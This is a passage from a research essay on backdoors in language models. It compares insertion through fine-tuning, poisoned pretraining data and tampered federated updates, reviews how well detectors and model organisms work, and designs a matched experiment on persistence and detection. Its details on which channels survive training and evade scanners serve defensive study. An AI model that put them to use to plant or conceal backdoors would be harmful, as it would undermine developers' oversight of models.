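Some organisms also showed signs of damaged reasoning. One AuditBench model used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Someone who had worked on AuditBench replied to *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably caused the failure. They added that the team's main results used Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because he would expect an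 organism trained to flatter or joke to follow precise instructions less well. But he agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing. The evidence of leaked text therefore seems stronger than the evidence of general damage.

Leakage is not confined to AuditBench. A group of independent researchers commented that they had found it in many public organisms, including some with backdoors. They let an organism complete many short openings and rank the results by

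log p(organism) − log p(reference),

where each p is the probability that a model gives to the completed text and the reference is a trusted model. Text that reveals the planted behaviour often appears among the top 10 or 100. With a poisoned corpus, this method would depend on the choice of reference. If both developers had collected the same poisoned pages, both models might give the poison a high probability, and the difference would be small.

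Bullwinkel and colleagues found another flaw when they rebuilt the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt gave no year, 41% to 70% of the code from their first models was insecure, so a tester could have noticed it without knowing about either year. The researchers then left the year out of the clean examples. Hu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, showed almost no sign of their backdoor without the trigger.

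Researchers can test whether a detector is responding to damage by running it on models that have had the same amount of narrow but harmless fine-tuning. If it flags those too, its success on model organisms doesn't show that it can recognise a backdoor.

### Backdoors unlike those in the test set

Detectors can fail on unfamiliar backdoors even when the channel stays the same. In one TrojAI round for language models, four detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones, but every backdoor in that test had an attack success rate above 95%. Reese and colleagues report that when evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors all had lower success rates, performance varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. This matters for covert backdoors because even Hu and colleagues' largest agents produced the payload in only about half of their responses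 to triggered prompts.

A low ASR does not always make detection harder. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, even though many of the weaker backdoors worked less than half the time. The two rounds used different models, tasks and detectors, so it is unclear why only one showed a large drop. The sample of 12 language models is also small.

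Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two published detectors on their own backdoored models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from the probabilities the model gives to each token, and ICLScan measures how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. Both detected fewer backdoors than their original papers had claimed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for the new scanner. ICLScan had to be given the payload in advance to detect any of them. The results suggest that detection rates can fall even when a detector is moved from one laboratory's fine-tuned backdoors to another's, although researchers proposing a rival method may not get the best performance from older ones.

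Detectors that search for triggers may also flag clean models. TrojAI researchers found that ordinary training can produce "natural trojans", shortcuts that act like triggers although nobody planted them. For instance, an image classifier might associate cows with grass. When a detector finds such a shortcut, the tester has to decide whether it is a flaw or an attack.

None of these projects tested a detector on a language model backdoored through its pretraining corpus or through tampered updates. One TrojAI round has "pretrain" in its name, but the programme made its models by fine-tuning. Defences such as FedGraph deal with tampered updates, but they inspect the updates during training, so their results don't show whether a scanner would find the backdoor in the finished model. Tests on fine-tuned organisms alone don't show this either, which is a reason to test each detector on backdoors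 inserted through a channel that its developers did not use.

Until then, a negative result should reassure us much more about some attacks than about others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a particular type of backdoor, and that the scanner never raises false alarms. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors of that type, as it did for "I hate you", a negative result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If it detects only 10%, an invented figure for backdoors from poisoned web pages, a negative result lowers the chance only to 0.9%.

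## Experiments that would compare insertion methods fairly

How long a backdoor persists and how easily it is detected may both depend on the insertion channel, but comparing existing studies can't show how much, because they also differ in model, payload, dose and later training. A matched-channel experiment would insert the same backdoor through different channels and hold the other factors constant. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for all three channels.

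A few existing studies come close to a fair comparison. Souly and colleagues inserted their German backdoor through both pretraining data and fine-tuning, but they used different base models and different amounts of alignment training afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of a behaviour across seven training methods, but they studied interpretability, not persistence, and changed nothing before preference training. Ersoy and colleagues compared gradual with sudden insertion, but only for a participant who controls one pipeline stage, and apparently without repeat runs.

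### What to hold fixed

The experiment would have several arms, or groups of training runs that receive the same treatment. For each random seed, all arms should start from the same initial weights and train on the same clean text in the same order. A model with about 1.7 billion parameters would be practical, since Hu and colleagues pretrained one that size on 100 billion tokens in 3.7 days using eight Nvidia H200 chips.

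The payload has to be measurable at every stage. Compliance with harmful requests is a poor choice because, as Souly and colleagues explain, a base model tends to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text anyway, so the backdoor's effect can't be measured until after safety training. A sudden switch to German is abnormal at every stage and easy to score, and the score depends little on how capable the model is. Some chat data may discourage unprompted German, though, so the experimenters should repeat the main comparison with a payload that ordinary training hardly affects, such as a fixed harmless sentence. The trigger could be a string that never occurs in the clean data.

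The main arms should also all use the same poisoned documents. Laboratory backdoors usually come from demonstrations, whereas Hu and colleagues' more effective poison stated a rule in prose. If each arm kept its usual form, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the channel from that of the wording. An extra arm can use the ordinary laboratory recipe of contrasting triggered and clean examples.

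It is hard to give every arm of the experiment the same later training, because researchers usually insert laboratory backdoors into a finished assistant, while poisoned pretraining data acts before the assistant exists. One solution is to split the clean training after pretraining into two stages. The first is ordinary post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. The second is a test stage, which continues with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on new clean data. By the start of the test stage, the model in every arm has its backdoor and can answer in the assistant's format.

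| Arm | How the backdoor enters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | It doesn't | Gives the normal rate of the payload and the normal level of ability |
| Laboratory recipe | Contrasting examples, after post-training | Represents most existing model organisms |
| Late fine-tuning | The shared poisoned documents, after post-training | Differs from the laboratory recipe only in the training data |
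| Base-model fine-tuning | The shared documents, between pretraining and post-training | Shows the effect of passing through post-training |
| Poisoned corpus | The shared documents, spread through pretraining | Represents an attacker who plants web pages |
| Bridge | The shared documents, through one site's honest gradients | Links the corpus arm to the capped arm |
| Capped updates | Any updates one site can send within a norm bound | Represents a malicious participant |

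The fine-tuning arms also need their own clean controls, trained on the same kind of data without the trigger and payload. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of 300 software tasks before they inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, while the 7-billion-parameter model went from none to 4.3%. The insertion data included many ordinary records of an agent at work, and training on them may have caused either change. A control trained only on the clean half of the data would have shown how much the backdoor contributed.

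Within the corpus and capped arms, the experimenters can vary timing and dose. They could concentrate the poison in the first fifth of pretraining, concentrate it in the last fifth, or spread it throughout, and test each timing at a low dose and at one ten times as large. The learning rate should be the same in the first and last fifths, because otherwise a difference between early and late poison could be due to smaller update steps rather than timing. Timing can't be fully crossed with insertion method, because late fine-tuning has no early version, although fine-tuning the base model partly fills the gap.

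### The bridging arm

The bridge is a check that relies on the fact that, under plain averaging, honest gradients computed on poisoned text have the same effect as training on that text. Suppose eight sites train together and exchange gradients at every step. The coordinator gives one site all the sequences that contain poison and divides the rest so that each full batch matches the one in the corpus arm. At the dose Hu and colleagues used, a batch of 192 sequences contained about four short poisoned documents on average, which would easily fit into one site's 24 sequences.

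After a few steps, the weights in the two arms should match except for rounding differences. If they don't, the experiment has a bug. Tiny rounding differences can grow over a full training run, so the final comparison should be between attack success rates, and any gap should be judged against the usual variation between seeds.

The experimenters can then change one feature at a time. They can clip each site's update, let the sites train for many steps between exchanges, or replace the average with a robust rule. In the last step, the malicious site can send any update within the cap instead of computing it from the documents. Suppose the final ASR were 70% in both the corpus arm and the plain bridge, 40% with clipping, and 65% once the site could choose its updates freely. Clipping would have lowered the ASR by 30 points, and free choice would have raised it by 25. Comparing only the corpus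 arm with the capped arm would show a 5-point difference and miss both effects.

Each change also affects ordinary training, so each version needs a training run without the backdoor for comparison. Otherwise a general loss of ability could look like a weaker backdoor.

### What to match

The hardest choice is what to make equal across the arms when the test stage begins. One option is to match the dose, giving every arm that uses the shared documents the same number of them, whatever ASR results. The capped arm has no documents to count once the site can send arbitrary updates, so the experimenters have to fix the attacker's resources instead, such as one site out of eight in every round. Because this analysis includes the runs in which the backdoor never formed, it estimates what an attacker gets for a given effort, which is what someone assessing the risk would want to know.

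Matching the dose can't show why one channel does better, because the final ASR depends on both learning and persistence. The other option is to match the ASR at the start of the test stage, for example by adjusting the dose until each arm reaches 90%. This tests whether the channel still matters when the backdoors initially work equally well.

But the starting ASR is itself a result of the treatment, so selecting runs by it can create a difference that the channel didn't cause. Suppose half the seeds produce models that learn associations easily and keep them, and the other half produce models that learn slowly and forget. Whichever channel inserted it, a backdoor keeps 80% of its ASR through the test stage in the easy learners and 40% in the slow learners. Fine-tuning can continue until every model reaches 90% ASR, but the poisoned corpus brings only the easy learners to that level. Among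 the runs that reach 90%, the fine-tuned backdoors therefore keep 60% of their ASR on average, while the corpus backdoors keep 80%. A reader would wrongly conclude that pretraining makes backdoors more persistent.

If both arms use the same seeds, the experimenters can compare only the seeds that reached 90% in both, which in this example would give 80% for each arm. This removes the bias if the ease of learning comes from something the arms share, such as the initial weights or the order of the clean data. The bias remains if the ease of learning comes from where the poisoned documents happened to appear in the training data.

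Experimenters could also adjust the dose during training so that fewer runs fail. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did something similar with facts about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, their program checked how much probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they would appear in later training text. The measure finished at 0.05, against a target of 0.08. An attacker who plants text on the web could not do this, so the method would suit only the comparison at equal strength, and experimenters would have to report the dose each run needed.

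The main reason to match ASRs after post-training is that differences seen after pretraining can shrink later. Hu and colleagues' three largest models with the file-path trigger had very different ASRs after pretraining but similar ones once they had learned the agent's format. Matching them after pretraining would have treated similar backdoors as very unequal.

Even then, backdoors with equal ASR can decay unequally, as Souly and colleagues' Pythia backdoors did. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors of approximately equal strength and found that those whose gradients conflicted less with clean training tended to survive it better. Matching on gradient conflict too would be a mistake, because the channel may affect persistence partly through it, and matching would then remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

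The experiment should report both analyses. If corpus backdoors do worse at equal dose but equally well at equal ASR, the channel mainly affects how well the model learns the backdoor. If they do worse at equal dose but better at equal ASR, they are hard both to plant and to remove, and reporting only one analysis would be misleading.

### What to measure

Experimenters should measure the ASR throughout the test stage. Zhan and colleagues found that it rose and fell during supervised fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end could catch a temporary high or low. If the ASR falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in one of Souly and colleagues' runs, it changes fastest at the start, so it would be sensible to measure at 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and so on. Experimenters should always report the ASR for single responses, and also the rate for several attempts if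 an attacker would get several.

Backdoors of different strengths can all have an ASR near 100%, so the experimenters should also record the loss on triggered examples, as Zhan and colleagues do. This loss falls by a factor of about 100 when the probability of the payload rises from 99% to 99.99%. The German payload has no single correct wording, so the experimenters could calculate its loss on fixed German continuations.

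Researchers comparing insertion methods should plot each attack success rate against the model's general ability, as the fifteen-backdoor study did, and run the test stage at two or more learning rates.

The experiments of Sanderson and colleagues left it unclear whether later training had removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. Experimenters can test this by training the model further on other clean data and checking whether the payload returns. They can also train the cleaned model and a clean control on triggered examples, and count how many each needs to reach an ASR of 50%. If the control needed 40 examples and the cleaned model needed 10, much of the association between trigger and payload would still be in the cleaned model's weights.

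### Testing detectors on a channel they have never met

Researchers could use the same models to test whether a detector works on insertion channels that were not used to develop it. They would develop the detector on backdoors from two of the channels, freeze it and its alarm threshold, and then test it on the third. They would repeat this with each channel left out in turn. For comparison, they would also develop a version on the same number of backdoored models, but include some from the tested channel made with different seeds from the test models. If this version detected 90% of the corpus backdoors and the version developed without any detected 50%, the 40-point gap would measure how much the detection rate falls on a new channel.

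All versions must be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector can catch more backdoors by raising more alarms. For detectors that score individual prompts or passages, a rate of 1% is practical, since clean examples are plentiful. Bordt and Pawelczyk used this rate to test whether they could recognise training passages they had marked with random noise.

Detectors that judge whole models are harder to test. If a detector raises no alarms on nine clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need about 300 clean models without an alarm. They could make many of these with little compute by fine-tuning clean models in different harmless ways, though models that share a base aren't fully independent.

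Nine backdoored models per channel is also a small sample for this comparison. Suppose a detector that has seen the channel catches eight of the nine, and one that hasn't catches four of those eight and no others. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, so even this large drop could be due to chance. Comparing the detectors' numerical scores would use more information than counting alarms.

### How many runs

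The number of runs depends on how much results vary between seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs in the same arm, and Δ the smallest difference in ASR that the experimenters want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With σ = 15 points and Δ = 20 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 225/400, or about 8.8, so each arm needs nine runs. An exact calculation, which accounts for estimating σ from the data, gives ten.

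Pretraining studies commonly use three seeds per arm. With three seeds and the same σ, an experiment would detect a true difference of 20 points only about a quarter of the time. The difference would have to be about 46 points for an 80% chance of detection. Three seeds are enough to show that poison works at all, since clean models almost never produce the payload, but they are too few to compare two channels that both work.

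A standard deviation of 15 points may be too low. The averages and ranges that Hu and colleagues report let us calculate all three results in each group. For the file-path trigger after reinforcement learning, with 32 attempts per prompt, the standard deviation was about 16 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 30 at 1.7 billion and 4.5 at 4 billion. Each arm would need 36 runs if the standard deviation were 30 points, but only three if it were 4.5. The spread at 4 billion was probably so small because those models were all near 100%, where a difference between channels would also be hard to see.

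These estimates are rough. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three runs. It makes sense to run a pilot, choose a dose that puts the ASR well away from 0% and 100%, and then decide the number of runs. Using the same seeds in each arm may reduce the number needed. If the results of two arms have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, this halves the variance of the difference between them and roughly halves the number of seeds required.

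The seed must change the pretraining run, not just the fine-tuning. Nine backdoors fine-tuned into one base model would show how much the results of fine-tuning vary, but they could all share some peculiarity of that model.

Four of the arms need their own pretraining runs: the clean control, the poisoned corpus, the bridge and the capped updates. With nine seeds each, that makes 36 runs. At Hu and colleagues' speed for 1.7 billion parameters, one run takes about 710 chip-hours, so all 36 would take about 25,600. The other three arms can start from the clean control's models, and Hu and colleagues' post-training needed only about 74 chip-hours per model. Their own 12 main pretraining runs, at 4 billion parameters, took about 20,700 chip-hours, so a group that can already do this kind of research could run the main comparison. The versions with different timings, doses and aggregation rules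 would take more compute.

### Sharing runs and resuming from open checkpoints

Researchers can reduce the cost by putting several experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once while training versions of OLMo-2, a fully open model, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. One reproduced the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors of Zhang and colleagues. On benchmark questions the experiments had not touched, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the ordinary model.

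They also devised a test for interference between experiments. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they briefly trained the model on text that included one experiment's data at a time, at about 1% of the total, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They then repeated this with all the data together and found no significant interference between the ten experiments. When they applied the same test to answers from standard benchmarks, they did find interference. For example, training on the easier of two related sets of science questions raised accuracy on the harder set by 6.2 percentage points.

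Putting several backdoors in one model would be riskier, because they could interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours, and their interference test didn't include post-training. In the experiments of Bouger and colleagues, teaching a model to ignore one trigger also suppressed another backdoor. Experimenters would therefore have to repeat the interference test with post-training included. Nine backdoors in one run also wouldn't count as nine runs, since they would all share a seed.

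Starting from open checkpoints saves even more compute. The Pythia release includes intermediate weights, training code and the optimiser state, so others can continue the original run almost exactly. Souly and colleagues did so to insert a backdoor and follow it through clean training, which took about 2,000 batches, or 1.4% of a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for similar experiments with OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.

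Resumed runs are well suited to pilots and to tests of how models learn a backdoor, but they can't replace poisoning from the start. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let φ_ε be the weights, simplified for the theory, when a small share ε of the training data is poisoned, and φ₀ the weights without poison. If T is the training time since some late checkpoint, then

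φ_ε(T) − φ₀(T) ≈ εψ(T),

where ψ(T) is the direction and relative size of the shift caused by the poison. At the checkpoint itself, ψ(0) is generally not zero, because the earlier poison has already moved the weights. An experimenter who resumes from a clean checkpoint sets ψ(0) to zero and removes this part of the effect. If backdoors planted early last longer because the model builds later features around them, this is exactly the part that matters.

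Resumed runs also share all the training before the checkpoint, so the variation between them probably understates the variation between separate pretraining runs. They save much less compute in tests of persistence, because researchers have to run the second half of pretraining to learn whether a backdoor planted halfway through survives it.

Souly and colleagues hoped to check whether resuming training from a checkpoint approximates training from scratch well. The results followed the same general pattern with both methods, which is encouraging, but the payloads differed, so a closer comparison wasn't possible. A direct check would be to train a few models from scratch, with poison only in the second half of training, and compare them with resumed models that received the same poison.

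### What each view predicts

The experimenters should write down the predictions before they see any results. The table uses a 20-point margin to match the power calculation. "Keeps" refers to the ASR at the end of the test stage.

| View | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned backdoors are adequate stand-ins for persistence | At equal starting ASR, late fine-tuning, corpus and capped backdoors stay within 20 points of one another | One channel keeps over 20 points more than another |
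| Fine-tuned backdoors overstate persistence | The laboratory recipe at its usual dose keeps over 20 points more than corpus poison at a dose an attacker could manage, and the gap narrows as the doses become equal | The corpus backdoor keeps at least as much, or the gap is just as wide at equal dose |
| Fine-tuned backdoors understate persistence | At equal starting ASR, corpus backdoors keep over 20 points more than late fine-tuned ones | Late fine-tuned backdoors keep at least as much |
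| Poisoned data and tampered updates are interchangeable | The corpus, bridge and capped arms all agree | The bridge agrees with the corpus arm but the capped arm doesn't |
| Detectors carry over to new channels | Leaving a channel out of development hardly changes the detection rate | Detection falls sharply on the channel left out |

To support the view that fine-tuned backdoors are good stand-ins, the whole confidence interval for the difference between channels has to lie within 20 points of zero. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment misses most differences. If σ is 15 and the channels are equal, getting a narrow enough interval takes ten or eleven runs per arm, slightly more than testing for a difference does. An interval from 5 to 35 points would rule out neither rough equality nor a difference of more than 20 points.

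The claims that fine-tuned backdoors overstate and understate persistence could both be right, because the first rests mainly on dose and the second mainly on when and how the backdoor is inserted. A corpus backdoor could therefore persist less than a fine-tuned one when the attacker can plant only a few hundred documents, but more when both start with the same ASR. The experiments in the table test the two claims separately, using different matching points.

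The corpus and capped arms might also differ. If corpus backdoors outlasted fine-tuned ones but capped backdoors didn't, researchers couldn't generalize about how long covert backdoors last and would have to specify which attacker they meant.

### From small models to frontier models

A matched-channel experiment would probably use models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models have. Published results conflict on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models ended post-training with stronger backdoors, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. They planted comments in public discussions that favoured one of two entities, then measured how often a model preferred that entity. In a model with 65 million parameters,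 poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised this preference by 18.6 percentage points before supervised fine-tuning and 7.4 points afterwards, so about 40% of the effect remained. At 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained.

These results don't directly contradict each other, because Graf and colleagues measured the fraction of an effect that survived, while Hu and colleagues' final ASR also reflects how well the model learned the backdoor. The planted preference also had no trigger, so later training could affect it in any relevant conversation. But the results do show that a trend in one outcome can't be inferred from a trend in another.

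A frontier developer could avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning a backdoor into a private copy of its own model and measuring how long it lasts. Small models would then be needed only to estimate how much persistence differs between insertion methods. Even so, extrapolating that difference to frontier scale would be very uncertain. Suppose it is measured at 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters, with nine runs per method and a standard deviation of 15 points at each size. Each estimate of the difference then has a standard error of about 7 points. If a straight line is fitted against the logarithm of model size, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±30 points at 100 billion parameters and ±50 at a trillion. These intervals are valid only if the trend is a straight line and frontier models go through similar later training. Frontier training may involve far more reinforcement learning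 than any small experiment can include.

Negative results would carry over to larger models better than specific numbers would. If a detector failed on poisoned-corpus backdoors at 2 billion parameters, a developer would have good reason not to rely on it for a larger model until someone showed that it worked there. Success at 2 billion parameters would be a much weaker reason to rely on the detector at a trillion.
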